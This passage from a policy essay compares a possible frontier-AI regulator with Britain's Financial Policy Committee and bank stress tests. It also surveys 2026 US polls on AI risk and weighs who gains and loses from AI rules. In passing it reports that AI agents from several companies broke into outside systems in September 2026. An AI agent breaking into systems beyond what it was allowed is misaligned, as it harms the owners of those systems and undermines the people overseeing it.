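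Legislators could apply the same approach to the regulator. They could check whether it tested every model the law covers, whether its testers had full access, whether outsiders managed to repeat its results and how quickly it acted on near misses. They could then see serious neglect within a year or two, without waiting for a catastrophe.

Checking whether the agency follows its procedures would expose a lazy agency, and perhaps one too close to the companies, but not a diligent agency that used the wrong tests. A hospital inspector can learn something by checking whether doctors wash their hands, because people know that hand-washing prevents infection. They know much less about which procedures prevent AI catastrophes. An inspector who had checked only whether Anthropic carried out its usual tests before the 2026 incidents might have found nothing wrong. Procedures can also turn into the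 box-ticking that Schuett and colleagues warn about.

One partial remedy is to treat the agency's findings as predictions. Before each release, the agency could publish what it thinks the model can do and which safeguards it expects to hold, and a year later outsiders could count its mistakes. Legislators would then have an outcome to examine before the next election, one that depends less on luck than the absence of a catastrophe does. The count would leave out dangers that nobody had discovered yet. It also could not show whether the agency had allowed too much risk, since an agency can predict a model's abilities perfectly and still approve a model it should have blocked.

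## Financial-stability committees as a precedent

Governments already ask unelected officials to prevent one kind of rare disaster, the financial crisis. After the crisis of 2008, many countries set up committees to run macroprudential policy, regulation that protects the financial system as a whole rather than individual firms. A decade without a banking crisis is weak evidence that such a committee is doing well, just as years without a disaster would be for an AI regulator. Legislators therefore needed other ways to set these committees' goals and check their work.

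### Britain's Financial Policy Committee

Parliament created the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) within the Bank of England through a 2012 Act. Its voting members are senior Bank officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, and outside experts appointed by the chancellor, Britain's finance minister. A Treasury official attends but cannot vote.

HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) restates the two ranked parts of the committee's objective. The committee must help to protect and enhance the stability of the UK financial system and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment. But the Act does not authorise the committee to do anything that, in its own judgement, would significantly damage the financial sector's capacity to contribute to growth in the medium or long term.

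Each year the chancellor sends the committee a public letter with recommendations. In October 2026, John Healey urged it to deliver its reforms of bank capital rules as quickly as possible, and to improve access to home ownership without harming financial stability. The committee must reply, and it can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons. The Bank's governor, who chairs the committee, answered the previous year's letter within a month (Bailey, 2025). A chancellor can press for looser rules, but must do so where Parliament and the newspapers can see it.

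The committee acts through directions and recommendations. A direction is an order to the Financial Conduct Authority or to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The committee can make recommendations to almost anyone, and those two regulators must follow the ones they receive or explain why they have not.

The Treasury and Parliament decide what the committee's directions may cover. The Treasury lists the permitted tools in secondary legislation, and both Houses of Parliament must approve each addition. In urgent cases the Treasury can add a tool first, but the power lapses after 28 days unless Parliament agrees. In 2014 the committee asked for power to limit mortgages relative to house values and borrowers' incomes. Parliament granted it for owner-occupiers in 2015 and for landlords later. Under HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations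 for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), when the committee wants the law changed, it should show that regulators cannot deal with the risk using their existing powers and that its proposal would work without doing more harm than good.

The committee must explain how it uses its main powers, publish a record of each meeting within six weeks, and issue a report on financial stability twice a year. Members also answer questions from MPs on the Treasury Committee. The law requires the chancellor and the governor to meet after each report, but the public may wait months to learn what they discussed. HM Treasury did not release its *Meeting minutes* (2026) for the February meeting until July.

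### Weaker committees in the United States and Europe

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010. The treasury secretary chairs it, and most of its other voting members head financial regulators with their own mandates. The council can recommend that those regulators tighten their rules, but it cannot order them to. Its strongest power is to designate a company that is not a bank as a threat to financial stability, which puts the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Two thirds of the voting members, including the treasury secretary, must approve a designation.

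In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, a large insurer, over the objection of its own independent insurance expert. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation. The council had examined what would happen if MetLife got into serious trouble but not how likely that was, although its own guidance had promised that it would. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The Trump administration dropped the government's appeal in 2018, and by that October the council had released every other company it had designated, except some market utilities such as clearing houses.

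An AI regulator that had to designate dangerous developers one by one could easily lose a similar case. It would have even less data on how likely a disaster was. A statute could avoid this problem by automatically covering companies above a certain size, just as the Federal Reserve's stress tests apply to banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets.

The European Systemic Risk Board has no binding powers. It can warn national governments and regulators about a danger and recommend a response, and recipients must act on a recommendation or justify not doing so. In 2016 it warned eight countries about their housing markets, and in 2019 it sent recommendations to six of them because it thought they had not done enough. The warnings may have helped national officials who already wanted to act, but three years between a warning and a recommendation is a long time when a danger is growing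 quickly.

### Resilience in place of stability

"Financial stability" is almost as vague as "AI safety". Tucker points out that nobody has proposed a monitorable objective for managing the ups and downs of credit. He would replace the goal of stability with a standard of resilience, which would require the financial system to be able to keep providing core services, such as payments and loans, under a given amount of stress. Elected politicians should choose that amount, or at least approve it, because greater resilience might mean less long-run growth.

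Tucker has suggested setting the standard as a limit on how often the public should expect a crisis like that of 2008, while Money and Banking has proposed a measure of how far national output could fall in bad conditions. A limit on frequency has the same weakness as a numerical cap on AI risk, because nobody can observe the frequency directly. Politicians may find it easier to choose a scenario that banks must withstand. Few could say whether banks should fail once in 75 years or once in 150, but they can discuss whether banks should survive a recession with 8.5% unemployment.

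Tucker also criticises traditional bank supervision as a "trust us" regime. Supervisors insisted they could not publish what they knew about a bank's condition, so legislators could not judge the supervisors' work until a bank failed. Regular stress tests with published results remove some of that secrecy.

### How a scenario becomes a capital requirement

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders would lose before its depositors and lenders lost anything. Regulators divide it by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more, to get its capital ratio. A bank with a ratio of 10% can lose an amount equal to a tenth of that total before its capital runs out.

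In 2025 the Bank of England tested the seven largest British lenders against a hypothetical crisis. In the scenario, set out in *Stress testing the UK banking system* (Bank of England, 2025), world trade falls by 20%, gas prices quadruple, British output shrinks by 5%, house prices drop by 28%, and the Bank's interest rate reaches 8%. The banks estimated their own losses over five years. Bank of England staff compared the estimates with each other and with their own models, adjusted them, and decided which of the banks' proposed remedies, such as cutting dividends, were realistic.

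The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) gives the results. The banks began with a combined capital ratio of 14.5%. In the first year, bad loans reduced it by 3.3 percentage points and trading losses by another 2.0. After income, expenses and other changes, the ratio reached a low of 11.0%. The legal minimum averaged 6.2%, or 7.8% with the extra capital that the most important banks must hold.

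Barclays came closest to its minimum of 7.2%. Its ratio fell by 4.2 points, from 13.5% to 9.3%. To avoid falling below the minimum in the same scenario, it would have needed a starting ratio of about 11.4% (7.2 + 4.2). A harsher scenario would raise that figure.

British supervisors do not turn this sum directly into a requirement. They also consider how well a bank manages its risks and use their own judgement. The American calculation is more mechanical. Each large bank has the same minimum, a buffer that depends partly on its stress-test results, and in some cases a surcharge because its failure would do exceptional damage. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) includes these examples, as percentages of risk-weighted assets:

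| Bank | Minimum | Stress buffer | Surcharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 4.5 | 2.5 | none | 7.0 |
| Goldman Sachs | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 11.4 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| DB USA (part of Deutsche Bank) | 4.5 | 11.5 | none | 16.0 |

Goldman Sachs must therefore have $11.40 of capital for every $100 of risk-weighted assets. If its capital falls below that level but stays above the minimum, the bank can keep operating, with limits on dividends and bonuses.

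In both countries officials choose the scenario, and so largely decide how safe the banks must be. When the Bank of England changed its method for 2025, it said the changes were consistent with its own committees' unchanged "risk tolerance". Deloitte, a consultancy, concluded that they had made the test less severe. The banks' combined ratio fell by 3.5 points in the 2025 test, compared with 5.2 in the 2019 test. The Bank says a new accounting standard makes banks record losses earlier, so keeping the old test would have raised capital requirements for no good reason. A fall of 5.2 points would still have left the banks at 9.3%, above the higher of the two thresholds. But a legislator would need considerable expertise to decide who was right about the severity.

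The committee also chose the overall level of capital. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains how the committee lowered its benchmark for the whole banking system from 14% to 13%, using a slightly broader definition of capital. It weighed the higher borrowing costs that capital requirements cause against the damage from more frequent and severe crises. The new figure is towards the lower end of the range its analysis suggested would be best for growth. The committee gave technical reasons for the cut, including a fall in the average riskiness of banks' assets. It kept to 13% in 2026 after consulting banks and others. The government had meanwhile been pressing for growth and competitiveness, and Healey welcomed the review's conclusions. The published evidence cannot show how much that pressure mattered. A minister's welcome is weaker than the political choice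 Tucker wants, because Parliament never voted on the figure.

American banks' stress buffers did not change after the 2026 tests, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted in February to freeze them until 2027. It wanted time to take account of public comments on its models. Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes, but it may also help banks arrange their assets to do well in the tests.

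### Which committees act

A committee's powers seem to affect whether it acts. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Committees and the Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, report that most financial-stability committees can only bring officials together to discuss risks, and can neither direct other agencies nor formally recommend action to them. In the 58 countries that Edge and Liang (2019) studied, three committees had direct powers of their own, and only about a quarter of the committees had both good procedures and good tools. Edge and Liang infer that governments cared less about whether anyone could act than about political considerations, such as giving the finance ministry a prominent role and not making central banks even more powerful.

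Their main test was the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that authorities can require when risks are building up and release in a downturn so that banks keep lending. The FPC normally sets it at 2% and has cut it to zero several times. *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, published in 2022, found that countries whose committees had tools and voting procedures were more likely to raise the buffer. An earlier version, *Financial Stability Committees and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Edge and Liang, 2020), also found that committees with fewer member agencies used the buffer more, and that strong committees responded more to credit growth, which is what the buffer is for. This is a correlation, and governments that worried more about financial crises may have both built stronger committees and raised the buffer.

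The buffer was most likely to go up where the committee itself or the finance ministry could set it. Giving a central bank that power had no similar effect. This counts against the assumption that independence from ministers makes regulators more cautious.

By contrast, *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation* (2019), by the economist Karsten Müller, found a pattern consistent with a commitment problem. The study covers 221 elections in 58 countries between 2000 and 2014. During economic expansions, authorities were less likely to tighten limits on mortgages and consumer credit as an election approached, particularly when its outcome was uncertain.

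The two findings may be compatible. A mortgage limit stops identifiable voters from buying a home, while a capital buffer applies to banks, and few voters have heard of it. Ministers may therefore be able to take precautions the public hardly notices, but not ones that take away something people want. Many AI safeguards, such as security requirements for developers, resemble the buffer. Delaying a popular model would be more like limiting mortgages, and insulation from ministers would be most useful for decisions of that kind.

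### Two crises the tests did not prevent

British pension funds nearly caused a crisis in September 2022. Many had borrowed to increase their exposure to government bonds. When the government announced large unfunded tax cuts on September 23, bond prices fell and lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England began buying bonds on September 28, and by mid-October it had bought £19.3 billion and stopped the spiral.

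The FPC had known about this danger. In 2018 it examined how pension funds would cope with a sudden rise in interest rates, but the rise in 2022 was larger and faster than it had allowed for. It also had no power to give directions about the funds. In March 2023 it recommended that the Pensions Regulator make sure the funds could withstand a rise of at least about 2.5 percentage points. The committee could set this precise standard only after a near-disaster had shown how severe the scenario should be.

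The American bank failures of 2023 exposed weaknesses in supervision and in the stress tests. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 9 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day. Signature Bank and First Republic failed soon after. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank was and had moved too slowly on the problems they did find. It also cited looser rules for banks of that size as a cause. The main scenarios in the Fed's stress tests at the time involved falling interest rates, so they would have been poorly suited to finding the problem.

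Regulators did learn from this. The Bank of England's 2025 scenario has interest rates rising to 8%, and British banks must hold capital against the kind of losses that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail. But experts understood the danger behind both episodes well in principle. An AI regulator would also have to prepare for dangers that nobody had seen.

### How far AI resembles banking

Designers of bank stress tests can draw on many past recessions and banking crises, and the Bank of England sets the size of its shocks partly by historical experience. No AI catastrophe has happened, so anyone writing an AI scenario would have to work from smaller incidents, experiments and knowledge of related dangers such as cyberattacks and disease outbreaks. Two competent teams might produce scenarios of very different severity, with no historical record for judging which was more realistic.

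Capital also protects a bank against losses from many causes. Capital held against a property crash can absorb losses from fraud or war, so regulators do not have to predict exactly what will go wrong. It cannot always stop a run, such as the one on Silicon Valley Bank. AI safeguards are more specialised. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a pathogen does nothing to stop it from breaking into a company's network. AI regulators would therefore need to be better than bank regulators at identifying dangers in advance, although they have less experience to draw on. They also lack a single figure, like the capital ratio, for comparing companies.

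The number of companies matters less than whether their results can be compared. Britain's test covers only seven banks, fewer than the twelve AI developers that METR found had published safety policies. But banks make similar loans and have decades of records on how many borrowers default. If one bank predicts unusually low mortgage losses, officials can compare its forecast with the others' and ask why. AI developers' safety tests, however, differ from one another, and a result from last year's model may not apply to this year's.

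Financial regulation differs most from AI regulation in what officials can do once a crisis has begun. A central bank can act as lender of last resort, lending to sound banks when panic has cut them off from cash. This often works because the banks are short of money, which the central bank can create. In 2022 the Bank of England stopped the spiral in the bond market with bond purchases that it could begin within days. Nobody has a comparable remedy for a released pathogen, or for a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but this does not undo an attack that has already succeeded.

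Bank regulators can therefore accept that some of their judgements will be wrong and rely partly on rescue. An AI regulator would have to rely much more on prevention, so its choice of how much risk to allow would matter more. This makes it harder to justify leaving that choice to a committee, as Britain has largely done with bank capital.

### What an AI regulator could copy

The method for controlling the FPC's tools does not depend on features unique to banks. A legislature could give an AI regulator a short list of powers, such as requiring certain tests or delaying a release, and vote on each addition. When a new danger appeared, the regulator would have to explain publicly why its existing powers were not enough. The 28-day rule would let a minister act quickly without giving the regulator a permanent new power. The yearly letter and reply could also be useful where ministers want an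 AI regulator to pay more attention to growth, because they would have to put the request in writing.

Tucker's resilience standard could be adapted too. Legislators could specify an attack that every developer's safeguards must survive, rather than order the regulator to prevent catastrophes. The attack might be ten skilled people trying for two months to get help with a biological weapon. Officials would turn this into a test, hire the attackers and publish each developer's result, as the Bank of England does for each bank. Legislators could debate whether ten people and two months were enough without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. They would need to revise the scenario often, and passing would show only that a developer could resist that kind of attack. Even a test of the right danger can be too mild, as the pension crisis showed.

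A government could also make likely targets more resilient without waiting for a new AI regulator. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, and that AI is making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee asked regulators to do more work on the use of AI agents in payments and financial markets. The committee cannot order a developer to change a model, but through the regulators it can push banks to prepare for an AI-assisted attack or the failure of an AI system they all use. Regulators of hospitals, power grids and water companies already have legal powers over those organisations and could do the same. They could ask, for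 example, how long a hospital could function without its computers, and they would not need to settle how dangerous frontier AI is first.

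## Whether public preferences about AI risk are settled

An agency that decides which AI models a developer may release needs to know how much AI risk voters would accept, whereas hospitals and power companies can prepare for AI accidents without knowing this. Tucker would make such an agency independent only if society's preferences were reasonably stable and concerned a major social cost.

### What would count as settled

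"Reasonably stable" is too vague to check against polls. A workable definition is that preferences are settled if supporters of both main parties share them, they change little over several years, and most people keep them after hearing the drawbacks of acting on them.

People agree on a purpose more easily than on a trade-off. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but people may disagree about how much economic growth, access to useful models or military advantage they would give up to make one less likely. Officials who approve or refuse a model have to make that trade-off, so the definition should cover it as well as the purpose.

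Preferences also differ from factual beliefs. Suppose two voters would both accept a yearly catastrophe risk of up to 1 in 1,000 in return for AI's benefits. If one thinks the risk is 1 in 100 and the other thinks it is 1 in 100,000, they will disagree about slowing AI down even though they tolerate the same level of risk. Better evidence could resolve their disagreement, but it would not help voters who agree on the size of the risk and disagree about whether to take it.

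Americans' beliefs about AI vary widely. In a Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). When the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Americans also disagree about which country leads in AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, more than a third named China (Seth 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). Those who did may judge the downsides of an American slowdown differently from people who think the United States has a long lead.

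### Agreement on the purpose

Democrats and Republicans largely agree about what the government should try to achieve on AI. In September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About half thought the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Members of the two parties gave similar answers on human control and innovation but diverged on competition with other countries (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

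Blunter questions get similar answers. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 76% prioritised safety most in AI and 12% prioritised innovation. Large majorities of both Democrats (80%) and Republicans (73%) chose safety. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that in May only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market.

General concern has also been fairly stable since 2023. The share of Americans telling Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed close to half. In the latest survey cited in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026), it was again 52%, while 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% were in the middle. Support for regulation also rose in 2023 and 2024. In a compilation by the campaign group Public Citizen,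 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry in September 2024, up 15 points in a year.

People in other countries are generally less worried about AI than Americans are. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI ranged from 16% in South Korea to about half in the United States, with a median of 34%. A level of caution that suits American voters might therefore be too strict for South Koreans.

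### How fast AI should develop

Voters agree less about the pace of development. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026:

| Pollster, date and sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January, 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
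| CBS News/YouGov, mid-September, 2,051 adults | AI companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, late September, 1,202 adults | AI companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC, late September, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, early October, 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

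CBS and Quinnipiac polls taken about a week apart both asked what companies should do, and their results differ by 22 points. Sampling error is too small to explain this. Quinnipiac mentioned "powerful" systems and offered stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives people a reason to choose one of those answers. CBS asked only about the speed of research and development. If a few words can change the answers of a fifth of the public, many people probably do not yet have a firm view about the pace of AI development.

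The gap between the parties was 10 points in January and 22 to 27 points in the autumn polls. In September, after AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and President Trump rejected the idea. Republicans may have followed Trump, but the pollsters asked different questions, so the wording could also explain the change.

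In the CBS poll, 12% wanted AI development to stop, 43% wanted it to slow down, 37% wanted it to continue at the current pace and 7% wanted it to speed up. Slowing down is the median choice, so it would beat each of the other options in a head-to-head vote if everyone prefers the options closest to their own. But most Republicans wanted at least the current pace, so a Republican government that followed its own voters could reverse a slowdown that a Democratic one had ordered. American climate policy fails Tucker's condition for much the same reason.

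### When the question states a cost

People can still support caution when a question mentions a drawback. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of people in that year's Axios Harris poll chose to have companies develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later, while 23% chose speed even if it led to mistakes. However, the question described slow development as getting it right, and few people will choose mistakes over that.

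It is unclear whether a majority would still support slowing AI down if it meant falling behind China. In one September 2026 poll cited in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), 60% wanted to slow AI down to make it safe "even if that means China gets ahead of us". In a Politico poll the same month, respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and Trump voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

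Other polls do not mention the drawbacks of the policy they ask about. In the summer of 2025, the pollster Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% were in favour, 16% against and 17% unsure. The question began by saying that some experts had proposed the idea, and it did not mention what a pause might delay.

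Even the questions about China did not specify how far ahead China would get, or how much safer Americans would be in return. An official deciding whether to hold back a model for six months would learn little from them. A more useful poll would ask people every year about the same few specific trade-offs, such as accepting a year's delay in new medicines to halve the risk of a catastrophe.

### How much voters care

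Few Americans base their vote on AI. Only 6% of The Argument's respondents put it among their two most important issues, so most of those who thought extinction was likely chose other issues. In an October 2026 New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important to their vote (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Was this the AI election?*).

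Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. This could help an independent agency, since voters may prefer unelected officials to politicians they distrust. But opinions on a subject people rarely think about can change quickly once the parties start campaigning on it.

Voters have acted on one AI issue, data centres. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. Unlike poll answers, these votes had consequences, because a town that turns a data centre away may lose jobs and tax revenue.

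Local votes on data centres are weak evidence of what the public thinks about catastrophic risk. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Someone could vote against a nearby data centre and be happy for a company to train the same model in another state. The places that held votes were also probably those where opposition was already strong. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a national survey of 1,330 people earlier in the year, found milder opposition, with 49% against new data centres in their area and 21% in favour. More Republicans were against (38%) than in favour (28%), so opposition crosses party lines.

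### What politicians and companies want

Public figures disagree far more widely about AI risk than about inflation. Most of the positions below come from statements that Hashim and colleagues collected in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes the bill in the first row.

| Who | What they want |
|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development |
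| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sam Altman (OpenAI) | "Pacing the frontier", meaning slower progress but no stop |
| Former president Barack Obama | More than voluntary standards set by a few companies |
| Senator Susan Collins, a Republican | A balance between AI's promise and its risks |
| Vice President JD Vance and the investor David Sacks | Companies that fear their own models should slow down or stop without asking for regulation |
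| President Trump | No slowdown, because "whoever wins AI, wins", though he accepts some guardrails |

People on each side also disagree with one another. Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate, broke with Trump and called for slower development. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks pacing alone would not limit the long-term risk enough.

The proposed ban is closer to public opinion than its place at one end of the table might suggest. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. But only 12% of respondents in the CBS poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's wanted AI development to stop. Many voters apparently oppose superintelligent AI but want development of current AI to continue, perhaps more slowly. They might therefore turn against a ban if its list of precursor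 traits covered models they already use.

### Whether broad support for regulation is enough

Supporters of an independent AI agency could argue that public preferences about AI risk are as settled as Tucker requires. People have never agreed on the best rate of inflation or on how many jobs they would give up to reduce it. They agree that high inflation is bad, and politicians or central bankers choose the number. If voters had to agree on the number too, central banks would fail Tucker's condition. Similarly, most Americans want AI under human control and few want the industry left alone, so Congress could choose an acceptable level of risk and an agency could enforce it.

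This is a good reason not to demand exact agreement, but the serious positions on AI are much further apart than those on inflation. Raising inflation from 2% to 3% would change most people's lives only slightly, and no major party campaigns for 10%. Proposals for AI range from outlawing some systems to leaving decisions about them to their developers. An agency that had to choose among these would be making one of the largest decisions in American politics.

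Support for "regulation" can hide this range. About three in four Trump voters in Politico's May poll wanted the government either to impose strict rules on AI companies or to set broad principles for them. Both groups favour regulation, but they could disagree about almost every model that came before a regulator. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% of Americans supported safety requirements that included approval by a government board before release, while only 7% preferred no regulation of developers. The board would have to certify that companies had properly accounted for extreme risks, but someone who supports the board may still want it to approve nearly everything.

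The polls therefore give a government good grounds to regulate AI, and perhaps to insulate officials who enforce a level of risk that elected politicians have chosen. They do not justify letting those officials choose the level.

### Whether delegation could settle the question

People may come to accept a policy because an institution carries it out well. If so, a government might not need to wait for settled preferences before creating an independent agency. For example, a Labour government in Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997 over the objections of the Conservatives, who accepted the change in 2000. Once inflation had stayed low for years, few politicians wanted to reconsider it.

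But the two parties already agreed on the goal. The previous Conservative government had adopted an inflation target in 1992, and the argument in 1997 was mainly about who should set interest rates to meet it. In the United States, the public was fed up with inflation before Volcker's Fed brought it down. In both countries, delegation strengthened an existing agreement about inflation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which began without such an agreement, did not create one, and its direction changed after the 2016 election.

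An AI agency would also find it harder to win public support by succeeding, because voters would notice when it held back a popular model but not when it prevented a catastrophe. It could more plausibly change voters' factual beliefs. If trusted testers showed that a model could or could not help an amateur make a pathogen, voters who disagreed only about the danger might disagree less. Testers can do this without the power to block a release, as the Bank of England published its advice on interest rates before ministers let it set them.

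## Winners and losers from frontier AI rules

Voters who agreed on how much AI risk to accept could still disagree about who should bear the burden of reducing it. A safety rule may give one company an advantage over another, or protect a power grid while delaying a new medicine. Tucker would not let an independent agency make big choices about who gains and who loses, and almost any frontier AI rule involves some of these choices.

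### The argument from distribution

The case for letting elected politicians decide who gains and who loses from a rule starts from the claim that the question has no technically right answer. An engineer can estimate how much a filter reduces the risk of a cyberattack, but cannot calculate whether start-ups or large companies should pay for it. Experts can still narrow the options. If two rules make people equally safe and one is cheaper for every company, officials can choose it without a vote, but expertise cannot settle the choice when each rule is better for different people.

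People who lose from frontier AI rules are also owed a say in them. An agency can invite comments on draft rules, but it may ignore what people send, and they cannot vote it out. Elections do not help every loser, though. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If so, some patients would die because development was slowed, but neither they nor anyone else could know in advance who they were. They are therefore unlikely to write to an agency or base their vote on AI policy.

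Finally, compensation usually needs taxes or public spending, which elected bodies control. But a legislature can arrange compensation beforehand, for example by setting up a fund for officials to pay out by formula, much as India's Finance Commission shares revenue among the states.

Under this argument, the legislature can therefore delegate decisions that cost people money, but it must decide how the burden should fall or at least write the formula for dividing it.

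### When a side effect becomes a big choice

Some rules are meant to distribute resources, such as a law that reserved computing power for universities. Most safety rules create winners and losers only as a side effect, as quantitative easing did. Tucker's distinction between the two depends on what officials intend, which is hard to prove because officials whose threshold spares a favoured company will say they chose it for safety.

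Size does not settle the matter either, since a rise in interest rates can move billions from borrowers to savers and few people want a parliamentary vote on each one. Under a more practical test, a side effect becomes a big choice if officials could have made people about as safe in another way that favoured different groups, a lot of money or power depended on the difference, and the statute did not tell them which to choose. Requiring every developer to block requests for help with pathogens would probably not count, but deciding which developers the law covers usually would.

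### Who gains and who loses

A rule that prevents a disaster benefits the whole public. The table leaves out that benefit and shows who is likely to gain or lose in other ways.

| Rule | Likely gainers | Likely losers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duties above a size threshold | Companies below the threshold | Companies just above it |
| Limits on publishing model weights | Developers that sell access to closed models | Small companies and researchers who build on published models |
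| Delay before release | Rivals with products already on sale | The waiting developer and its customers |
| Cap on capability growth | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |
| Federal law that overrides state law | Developers that operate nationally | Residents of states with stricter rules |

**Size thresholds.** Audits and safety staff cost roughly the same whether a company is large or very large. If they cost $10 million a year, they would take 2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales and 0.02% at one with $50 billion. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft House bill from June, the Great American AI Act, whose main duties would begin at $500 million of annual revenue. A company at $490 million might then refuse a $20 million contract, because crossing the threshold would make the deal unprofitable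 unless its profit margin was above 50%. A year of the bill's maximum fines, at $1 million a day, would take 73% of revenue at the company with $500 million in sales and less than 1% at the one with $50 billion.

Duties that increase with a developer's size reduce this problem. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model, and larger ones to also register and undergo a yearly audit, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising proposal to date, partly because it can adapt as models change.

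The measure used to decide which companies are regulated also creates winners and losers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) criticises thresholds based on the computing power used in training. As computing gets cheaper, such a threshold covers more companies, and developers have reason to stay just below it. It can also miss capable models. In 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding, although it was almost certainly below the threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies according to measures such as yearly spending on AI research. Unlike a revenue threshold, this would cover a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything.

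**Published weights.** Nvidia, whose chips run other companies' models, has a commercial interest in open-source AI, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. According to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), their chief executives have disagreed about open source all year. Both may be sincere, but an agency that restricted the publication of weights would be deciding between two business models. A restriction would also affect people who defend computer networks. Leicht (2026) worries in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that they will still be dealing with Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, when someone publishes an open equivalent. Sales figures would understate the losses from a restriction, because people who download a free model pay its developer nothing.

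**Delays.** An agency with too few testers would make a distributive choice whenever it decided whose model to test first. Suppose a new model would lead the market for 180 days before a rival overtook it. If officials delayed only this model by 60 days, its developer would lose a third of its lead. If they later delayed the rival by 60 days too, the lead would still last 180 days, and customers would bear most of the loss. The statute could remove most of the agency's discretion over whom to test first by requiring it to test models in the order they arrive.

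The Great American AI Act would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and displace a California rule requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Developers would benefit from a single set of rules, since states may count computing power differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered.

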